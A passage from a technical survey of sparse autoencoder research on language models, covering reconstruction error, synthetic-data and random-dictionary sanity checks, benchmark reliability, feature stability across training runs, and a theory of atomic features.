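The dense part is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot represent, such as noise or some nonlinear structure. The introduced error comes from the SAE's own inaccurate directions and strengths. The researchers think the linearly predictable error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, while the nonlinear remainder is mostly introduced error. They tested this by adding known amounts of noise to artificial activations made from an SAE's own output, and to the SAE's copies of them. The nonlinear remainder closely followed the noise in the copies and barely responded to the noise in the activations. But the method did not work as expected on activations made from random vectors, so it depends on the artificial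 data having a realistic structure.

Other tests also suggest that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its features were harder to interpret. Both differences were modest. Both parts raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part also matters to the model's predictions.

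In the middle layers studied, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same as long as the number of active features did not change. Larger dictionaries therefore seem to recover missing features without removing the nonlinear error. A better method of choosing feature strengths for a fixed dictionary reduced total error by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. This makes it less likely that the nonlinear error comes only from a weak encoder, though its cause is still uncertain.

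### Comparing SAE errors with random errors

Errors of the same size can affect a model's output by different amounts, depending on their direction. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared an SAE's copy of an activation with a random vector at the same distance from the original. The copy changed GPT-2's next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did, depending on the layer. This was worrying because it suggested that SAEs systematically leave out or distort whatever the model relies on most.

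Gurnee also considered a less alarming explanation, that random directions may be a poor comparison because activations do not vary equally in all directions. Suppose a model's later layers use only 100 of the 768 dimensions at some layer. A random error would have about 13 percent of its squared length in those 100 dimensions, and the rest would have no effect. An error of the same size made of leftover pieces of real activations would have much more of its squared length in those dimensions, and so do more damage.

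Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found evidence for this explanation. They built a better baseline from the difference between two random activations, which made it independent of the activation they were changing. Compared with this baseline, the SAE errors were no longer unusually damaging.

SAE errors therefore do not seem especially harmful for their size. But they do about as much damage as other realistic changes to an activation, so we cannot assume that the unexplained variance has no effect on the model's behaviour.

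### Dictionaries for one subject

Training a dictionary on a narrower range of text can reduce the error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers (50 million tokens). They compared these with Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of the same Gemma 2 models.

The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance and scored higher on loss recovered. A linear map could predict less of their remaining error, which suggests that they had learned medical features that the general dictionaries lacked. Their features included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for disturbances of taste. Gemma Scope's features on the same material included ones for the word "often" and for forms of the verb "get".

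This fits the frequency rule from the census of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, because concepts that are rare in general text can be common in text on a single subject. A disease that appears once in 100 million tokens of general text might appear once in 100,000 tokens of medical text, which would put it well above the threshold for a dictionary of moderate size.

O'Neill and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its subject requires. The SAEs still left some variance unexplained, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear, the kind that Engels and colleagues found hard to reduce. Researchers also have to choose the subject in advance, as they do when they add text about a hazard to an SAE's training data.

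### A certificate for the spliced model

Splice cost is normally an estimate from a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn such measurements into a mathematical guarantee about average behaviour on new text. They first run the SAE on a calibration sample and record the set $G$ of all features that become active. They then consider a spliced model that may use only the features in $G$. Their basic inequality is

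$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

- $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss on new text, and $R(h_G)$ is the restricted spliced model's.
- $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference between the losses of the original model and the unrestricted spliced model.
- $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside $G$, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss that this could cause.

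The right-hand side is estimated from a sample, so the full bound adds a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. The bound then holds with 95 percent probability. The proof assumes that the test texts are independent random samples from the same source as the new text. It also requires the loss to have a maximum, which the researchers ensure by mixing the model's predictions equally with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. They tested GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on sequences of 32 tokens from C4, a collection of English web pages.

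For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the restricted spliced model had a loss of 6.21 bits, $\epsilon$ was 0.92 and the term for missing features was about 0.05. With 10,000 test sequences, the margins added 0.75, which gives a bound of 7.92 bits on the original model's loss. The measured loss was 5.3 bits. Testing the original model directly gives a much tighter bound, so this bound is useful only for checking whether the SAE preserves enough information to support some guarantee.

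Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal set a low standard, calling a bound meaningful if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, about 17 bits for Llama. The table uses a stricter version of the bound, which adds a further margin to cover all possible sets of features of the same size as $G$.

| Llama-3-8B layer | Loss of spliced model, in bits | Same most likely next token as original | Test sequences needed to pass |
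|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | Never passes |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | Never passes |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 47% | 150,000 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 10,000 |

At layer 20, the spliced model passed even though its most likely next token differed from the original's almost two-thirds of the time, so passing doesn't rule out large changes in behaviour. Some of the damage at the early layers, where the model failed, may come from the test itself, because the researchers kept only 64 active features per token, while the Llama SAEs were trained with 192. GPT-2 showed much less difference between layers.

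Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do not claim that the certificate shows whether features are interpretable or correctly labelled. It also applies only to text like the test sample. The bounds remained meaningful when the researchers replaced 15 percent of the tokens at random, but not on sequences of entirely random tokens. A guarantee for long conversations, or for prompts designed to provoke rare behaviour, would need a new sample of those inputs.

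## Tests with known answers and with random dictionaries

Researchers don't have a full list of a model's underlying features to check an SAE against, so they use two other tests. In one, they build data from features they chose themselves and count how many the SAE recovers. In the other, they compare a trained SAE with one that has random parts, which limit what it can learn. If the random version scores about as well on some measure, a high score on that measure is poor evidence of coverage.

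### A known list of 3,200 features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them together at varying strengths. The data therefore had exactly the structure that SAEs assume. Each SAE's settings also matched the data, with 3,200 dictionary entries and about 20 active at a time. The researchers counted a true feature as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

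In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, which is closer to real text, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000.

| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
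| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When features occurred with unequal frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. Variance explained alone therefore gave no reason to prefer TopK. The SAEs recovered the frequent features and missed the rare ones, much as the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries did. An SAE can explain much of such data with few features, because the most common 8 percent make up about 55 percent of all occurrences.

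When the features had equal frequencies, TopK found nearly all of them, so the data contained enough information to identify them. The other three designs found almost none but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each activation makes training less likely to settle on another set of directions that reconstructs the data fairly well.

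### What artificial data assume

Tests on data like these only make sense if there is a definite set of features to find. Lewis Smith's doubts about the strong feature hypothesis are relevant because, if a real model has no such set, a recovery rate of 8 percent has no equivalent there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, reply that artificial data provide a minimum standard. An SAE that fails on data built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis is unlikely to work on a real model, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

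This reply works only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations. Korznikov and colleagues think theirs are easier, because their features occur independently and real ones do not. But their space is crowded. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add noise of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ to the reading of every other feature. About 40 of the inactive features would then have readings as high as that of an active one. A trained network can adjust its directions to limit this interference, but the random directions here are fixed. The recovery rates of 7 to 9 percent are therefore not estimates for Gemma or Claude.

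SynthSAEBench is less crowded and more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and some features tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the feature directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They gave their SAEs only 4,096 entries, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer entries than there are features.

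None of the tested designs recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs came closest, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. A design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly. It picks the entry that best fits the activation, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. This improved the reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions instead of learning the true features.

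Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on this benchmark, where Matryoshka came last. With 20 active entries, it explained 77 percent of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest learned direction was 0.31. TopK explained 90 percent of the variance, with an average similarity of 0.64. Both groups found dictionaries that reconstructed activations well but recovered features badly. They used different settings and scored recovery differently, so it is unclear which design is best.

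### Chess, Othello and a sentence with two names

Models trained on board games are a compromise, because they learn their own features but researchers can still list things they demonstrably represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small language models, one trained on transcripts of chess games and the other on Othello. The transcripts contain only moves, but probes can read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations almost perfectly. The list of possible piece positions has 768 entries for chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 for Othello.

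The researchers scored each SAE in two ways. For the single-feature score, they found the feature that best detected each entry on the list and averaged the F1 scores. For the whole-board score, they kept the features that were at least 95 percent precise for some entry and predicted that a piece was on a square whenever any feature for that entry was active. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. The table shows the best results.

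| Method | Chess, single feature | Chess, whole board | Othello, single feature | Othello, whole board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Karvonen and colleagues call the single-feature score "coverage", but a score of 0.48 does not mean that the SAE found 48 percent of the list. Suppose one feature is active on half of the positions with a knight on f3, another is active on the other half, and neither is active elsewhere. Each has perfect precision and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is only 0.67, but together they identify the knight every time. The gap between the two scores therefore suggests that the SAEs held most of the information about the board but spread it over several features. The remaining gap between the SAEs and the probes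 suggests that some information was missing or hard to read from precise features.

Dictionaries with 8,192 entries did better than those with 4,096 on both board scores, which rely on the known list, although the two sizes looked equally good by the usual measures of loss recovered and number of active features.

People chose the list here too, and the figures may not apply to ordinary language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that far more features are active at once in an Othello model than in language models, and that the number rises as the board fills up.

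In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) made a reference dictionary for GPT-2 Small from labelled examples. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that the model relies on three facts: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. To get a direction for each possible value of each fact, the researchers averaged the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. They could then change Mary to Anna by subtracting the "Mary" direction and adding the "Anna" direction. In more than 80 percent of cases, edits like this gave the same next word as transplanting the real activation from a matching prompt.

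The SAEs were much worse at this. In SAEs trained only on such sentences, editing up to six features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name of the recipient. SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more edits for a noticeable effect.

Makelov and colleagues traced one of the gaps. At one point in the model, both names mattered about equally to the output, but the SAEs learned many features for the recipient's name and few for the repeated name, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the recipient's directions, the SAEs found more of the missing features. A small difference in length was therefore enough to make the SAEs miss something the model used. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more features with no clear meaning.

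### Dictionaries with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The SAE can learn when to use each direction, but it cannot learn the directions themselves.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which activations a feature responds to. The SAE can learn only the threshold for each feature and the direction it adds.
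- In the partly frozen version, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains as usual.

They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The table shows results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds. The probing scores are accuracies, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test uses features to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language Parisians speak.

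| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Partly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the random versions match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse than the trained SAE in editing, while the editing figure comes from the partly frozen version, which did worse in probing. Across the layers, models and designs in their main comparison, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing, and they were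 better in all 30 for variance explained.

The partly frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training can turn that component in any direction perpendicular to the starting point, so a partly frozen entry can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature of the model. That is about 30 times what chance would give, since two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this Gemma 2 2B layer typically overlap by about 0.02.

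Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with any given feature. This rules out close matches for nearly all features, but the SAE can still learn a lot. Even if each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, the component that is free to change can have a length of 0.31, about 15 times the typical overlap between random directions. This makes it less surprising that scores for probing and editing fell only slightly under that limit.

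Freezing also has to affect the part of the SAE that a measure tests. An interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. The encoder can still learn sensible patterns when the decoder is frozen or partly frozen, but not when the encoder itself is frozen. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of BatchTopK features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Interpretability scores therefore did distinguish the fully trained SAE from the one with a frozen encoder.

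The editing test had a different weakness. Its score averages how well a method changes the chosen fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so a method that changed nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.53, and the frozen versions scored 0.48 to 0.52. The frozen versions came close partly because the trained SAE did little better than a method that changed nothing.

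The frozen decoder's probing score is the most damaging result for SAEs, because none of the decoder's directions came from training. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of entries, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance. A good single-feature probe is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the model's own direction for that concept. But they go too far in concluding that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models. Their evidence is that frozen TopK SAEs do nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma. If these measures can't detect whether an SAE has recovered the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to recover them.

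The results also depend on the choice of test. Makelov and colleagues had already tried SAEs with frozen random decoders on their sentences with two names. These SAEs were much worse at editing than fully trained ones, but about as good as SAEs trained on general text.

### SAEs on untrained models

Another way to test a measure is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. An untrained transformer has learned nothing about language, so an SAE trained on its activations cannot find learned concepts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on randomised and trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers gave a language model each feature's label, along with text in which some tokens were marked, and asked it to judge whether the marks fitted the label. In the larger models, features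 from randomised networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of words, the scores fell almost to chance.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences. Suppose an input is the sum $z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2$ of two word directions. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix $W$ gives

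$$W(z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2) = z_1 (W v_1) + z_2 (W v_2)$$

The directions have changed, but the sum still has the same two parts with the same strengths, so an SAE can find them. Real transformers are not linear, but experiments with small random networks suggest that they can preserve such structure and perhaps strengthen it.

Features from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to label. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as it should if features become more abstract, but stayed low in randomised models. This measure therefore revealed a difference between the two kinds of dictionary that the average interpretability score did not.

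The chess and Othello results support the same conclusion. SAEs on randomised game models did very badly, probably because a piece's position depends on a whole sequence of moves and cannot be read from a single token. An interpretability score is better evidence of learned features when the label describes something that cannot be identified from individual words.

### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers often choose between SAE designs by their scores on SAEBench, which includes the probing, interpretability and editing tests described above. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked how noisy six of its measures are and whether they improve as an SAE trains. Where possible, Chanin also checked whether the measures agree with how well SAEs recovered the true features in artificial data.

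To measure noise, he ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, the scores of two single runs must differ by about $3.9\,s$ before the difference is reliable at the 95 percent level.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
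| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds cover only noise in the evaluation, and retraining the SAE adds more. The editing scores of the fully trained BatchTopK SAEs in the Gemma table above had a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each, the variants could be confidently distinguished on only 7 of 34 scores, 4 of which measured reconstruction.

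Two of the six measures failed badly. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then remove the features most associated with gender and see how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation, they remove the features that matter most to one probe and check whether other probes are unaffected. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better.

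Chanin also calculated how well scores agreed with true recovery across 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, a few deliberately damaged ones, and a perfect dictionary. He used rank correlations, where 1 means the score and true recovery rank the dictionaries in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

- Probing for single features that the dictionaries had room to learn had correlations of 0.70 with one feature, 0.76 with four and 0.49 with sixteen.
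- Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at the standard setting of 10 features.
- Spurious correlation removal reached 0.65 with 10 features but fell to −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Probing was therefore the best guide to recovery among the measures he could check. He could not run this check on interpretability or causal editing, because those measures need real text or a real language model. The check's results also depend on the assumptions built into the artificial data.

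A measure that ranks dictionaries correctly may still give little information about how much they miss. Single-concept probes using 16 features were more than 99 percent accurate on almost every trained SAE. Yet the average similarity between the learned directions and their matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, and every dictionary had only a quarter as many entries as there were true features.

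## Do the same features return when the dictionary is trained again?

If a dictionary lists a model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations with a different seed should learn the same features, and a larger dictionary should contain them along with others. Researchers can check both without a list of known concepts.

Training leaves features in no particular order, so they have to be matched before two dictionaries can be compared. The usual test takes one feature's direction, finds the nearest direction in the other dictionary, and counts the two as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Directions at that threshold are about 46 degrees apart, so a match can be fairly loose. It is still very unlikely to occur by chance, because random directions in a model's activation space are nearly perpendicular.

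### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter test. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximise the average similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions, which determine when each feature is active. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

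Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. After seven more dictionaries were trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. That share fell slowly with each added dictionary and seemed to level off above zero.

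Features that appeared in only one run tended to have less accurate labels, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in another run was almost unrelated, so someone reading only that run's dictionary would not have discovered it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic in *Position* (2025), reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This figure is the average similarity of all matched pairs, so it isn't comparable with the 30 percent for Llama. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass the 0.7 threshold.

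A theorem also gives a reason to expect agreement between training runs. If every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ features, and no two different combinations of $k$ features produce the same vector, then enough examples determine the whole dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. In a test with 16 artificial features in 8 dimensions, the directions learned by a TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. Real SAEs do not meet the theorem's conditions, because they never reconstruct activations perfectly. The theorem also requires $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ suitable examples for a dictionary of $d$ entries. For 16,384 entries and $k = 64$, this is a number with more than 300 digits.

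On real models, SAEs with an L1 penalty have been more reproducible than TopK SAEs, both in Paulo and Belrose's tests and in later work. But agreement between runs does not show that a method has found the right features. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, yet those directions need not match the variables a model uses. Disagreement is more informative, because if two runs produce different lists of features, at least one list is incomplete or wrong.

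### Features that do not return

A feature can fail to return because the new dictionary lacks the information that the feature carried, or because the new dictionary expresses that information with other directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these cases. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and 64 active features per token, and applied the nearest-direction test.

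On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features were stable (returning in at least 95 percent of runs), and about 10 percent were unstable (returning in at most 5 percent). The average is much higher than the 30 percent for Llama, but the test was easier and the model and dictionaries were smaller. Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

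Unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and responded more often to fragments of words. Removing randomly chosen unstable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But the features with the largest effect on the loss can be mostly unstable, as Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2.

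The unstable directions from each run lay mostly within a limited region of activation space, and this region was similar from run to run. The main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. The SAEs therefore often seem to describe the same region with different directions. The region is still broad, with an effective dimension, by one measure, of about 60 percent of the full space, compared with 80 percent for stable features.

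Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, while another 20 all lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When a feature like this has no match in another run, the SAE may still have captured the information it carries. The experiment shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to cause instability, but they do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

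Retraining the dictionary can also distinguish trained models from randomised ones, which interpretability scores often fail to do. With the same procedure, the share of stable features was far lower in a GPT-2 with random weights.

### More training data

In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell as the SAEs' training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but levelled off at about 8 percent.

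In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's strict test to compare SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. The third column is the share of features that get the same partner from the encoder and decoder pairings, and the last column also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

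| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but most of their features had still not settled. A good reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that another training run would produce the same features.

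The overlap might be even lower with a new random seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random weights.

More data does not guarantee agreement either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries converge as data grows if the training objective has a single best dictionary and training finds it. If several sets of directions describe a plane equally well, no amount of data will determine which set training finds.

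### Finer features and new ones

Features also change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. If larger dictionaries only split features, smaller ones would be less detailed but still complete.

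Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching. Suppose an activation is (4, 3) and the smaller SAE has only a direction along the first axis, so it reconstructs the activation as (4, 0), with a squared error of 9. Adding a feature along the second axis, with strength 3, removes the error. Adding a second version of the existing feature changes the reconstruction to (8, 0) and raises the squared error to 25. A feature that lowers the error therefore adds new information, while one that raises it duplicates an existing feature and should replace it.

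The researchers trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2's residual stream, with 768 to 98,304 entries. They counted a feature as new if its similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, because such features usually reduced the error. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

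The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete as well as coarse. It had only as many entries as GPT-2's activations have dimensions, so this is not surprising, but each of the next three doublings in size also added new features that reduced the error. The comparison can't show that the larger dictionary of any pair is complete, and reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size.

Stitching also revealed features in larger dictionaries that were close to several features in a smaller one. These looked like combinations, like the earlier "red circle" entry. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. They used it to represent 49,152 directions as sums of directions from a list of 2,304, with an average of about four per sum.

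A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test such breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to choose the feature from five options. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

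Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. Their evidence that small dictionaries miss features is stronger than their evidence that large ones contain compound features. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, and even a perfect breakdown would not show that the model builds its Einstein feature from those parts. The study covered only two language models and none of the largest dictionaries.

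### The theory of atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who had also worked on the 2025 paper about discovering unknown concepts, proposed a theory that could reconcile these findings with a fixed list of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they assume that a model builds each representation from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, with at most $K$ active at once. They prove that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms will still recover the most common ones if it allows the right number of active features and trains well. As the dictionary grows, it adds rarer atoms and keeps the common ones. They call this the recovery principle.

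Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. A dictionary of $m$ entries is sure to recover atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The atom must be common enough to stand out against the combined frequency of all those for which the dictionary has no room. The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, it covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary 100 times larger is sure to recover only 10 times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than that.

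Peng and colleagues tested the principle's three predictions on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on embeddings of about 90 million texts.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features of a small dictionary have a match in every larger one | About 70% did for dictionaries of 4,096 entries |
| Dictionaries trained on different data share features | 26–59% shared, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
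| Large enough dictionaries hold both general features and their special cases | Average recovery of word prefixes, places and species was best at 65,536 or 131,072 entries, at every level of generality |

The third prediction concerns splitting and absorption. In the Gemini model, a dictionary of 512 entries had a feature for words beginning with "a" that was active on 96 percent of the words beginning with "ab". At 2,048 entries, the best feature for "a" was active on only 24 percent of them, because another entry was active on "ab" words instead. At 131,072 entries, the best feature for "a" was active on 95 percent of them, and there was a separate feature for "ab". The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest one, which suggests that splitting comes mainly from allowing too few active features.

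On this account, compounds like Einstein appear when a dictionary is too small or too sparse. An SAE with room for the nine coloured shapes described earlier learns those combinations instead of the six basic features, but this doesn't contradict the proofs, which assume that the strengths of active features vary freely. If one activation contains twice as much "red" as "circle" and another the reverse, they point in different directions, and no single "red circle" entry can reproduce both. Whether strengths in real models vary this freely is an empirical question.

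The test results are encouraging but not decisive. The first prediction is worded as "many", with no number given. The share of lasting features fell to 49 percent for Gemini and 39 percent for the Llama-based model at 32,768 entries, even though those features had fewer larger dictionaries to match. The overlap between dictionaries trained with different seeds also fell with size, from 92 percent for two Gemini dictionaries of 512 entries to 54 percent for two of 32,768.

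It is also unclear whether the results carry over to the activations that most SAE research studies. An embedding model summarises a whole text in one vector, while a language model's activation at a single token also contains intermediate steps towards the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Evidence from GPT-2 doesn't clearly support the results. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 80, the unstable share grew from 5 to 12 percent, though 80 may have been too many for a dictionary of that size.

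Even if the theory holds for language models, it implies coverage of only the common features. A dictionary of practical size would still lack the rare ones, as the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries did.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, gives a rough estimate of how many features a model has. Suppose two dictionaries have $n_1$ and $n_2$ features and share $s$ of them, and that each is a random sample from the model's $N$ features. The share of the second dictionary that also appears in the first should then equal the first dictionary's share of the whole:

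$$\frac{s}{n_2} = \frac{n_1}{N} \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{s}$$

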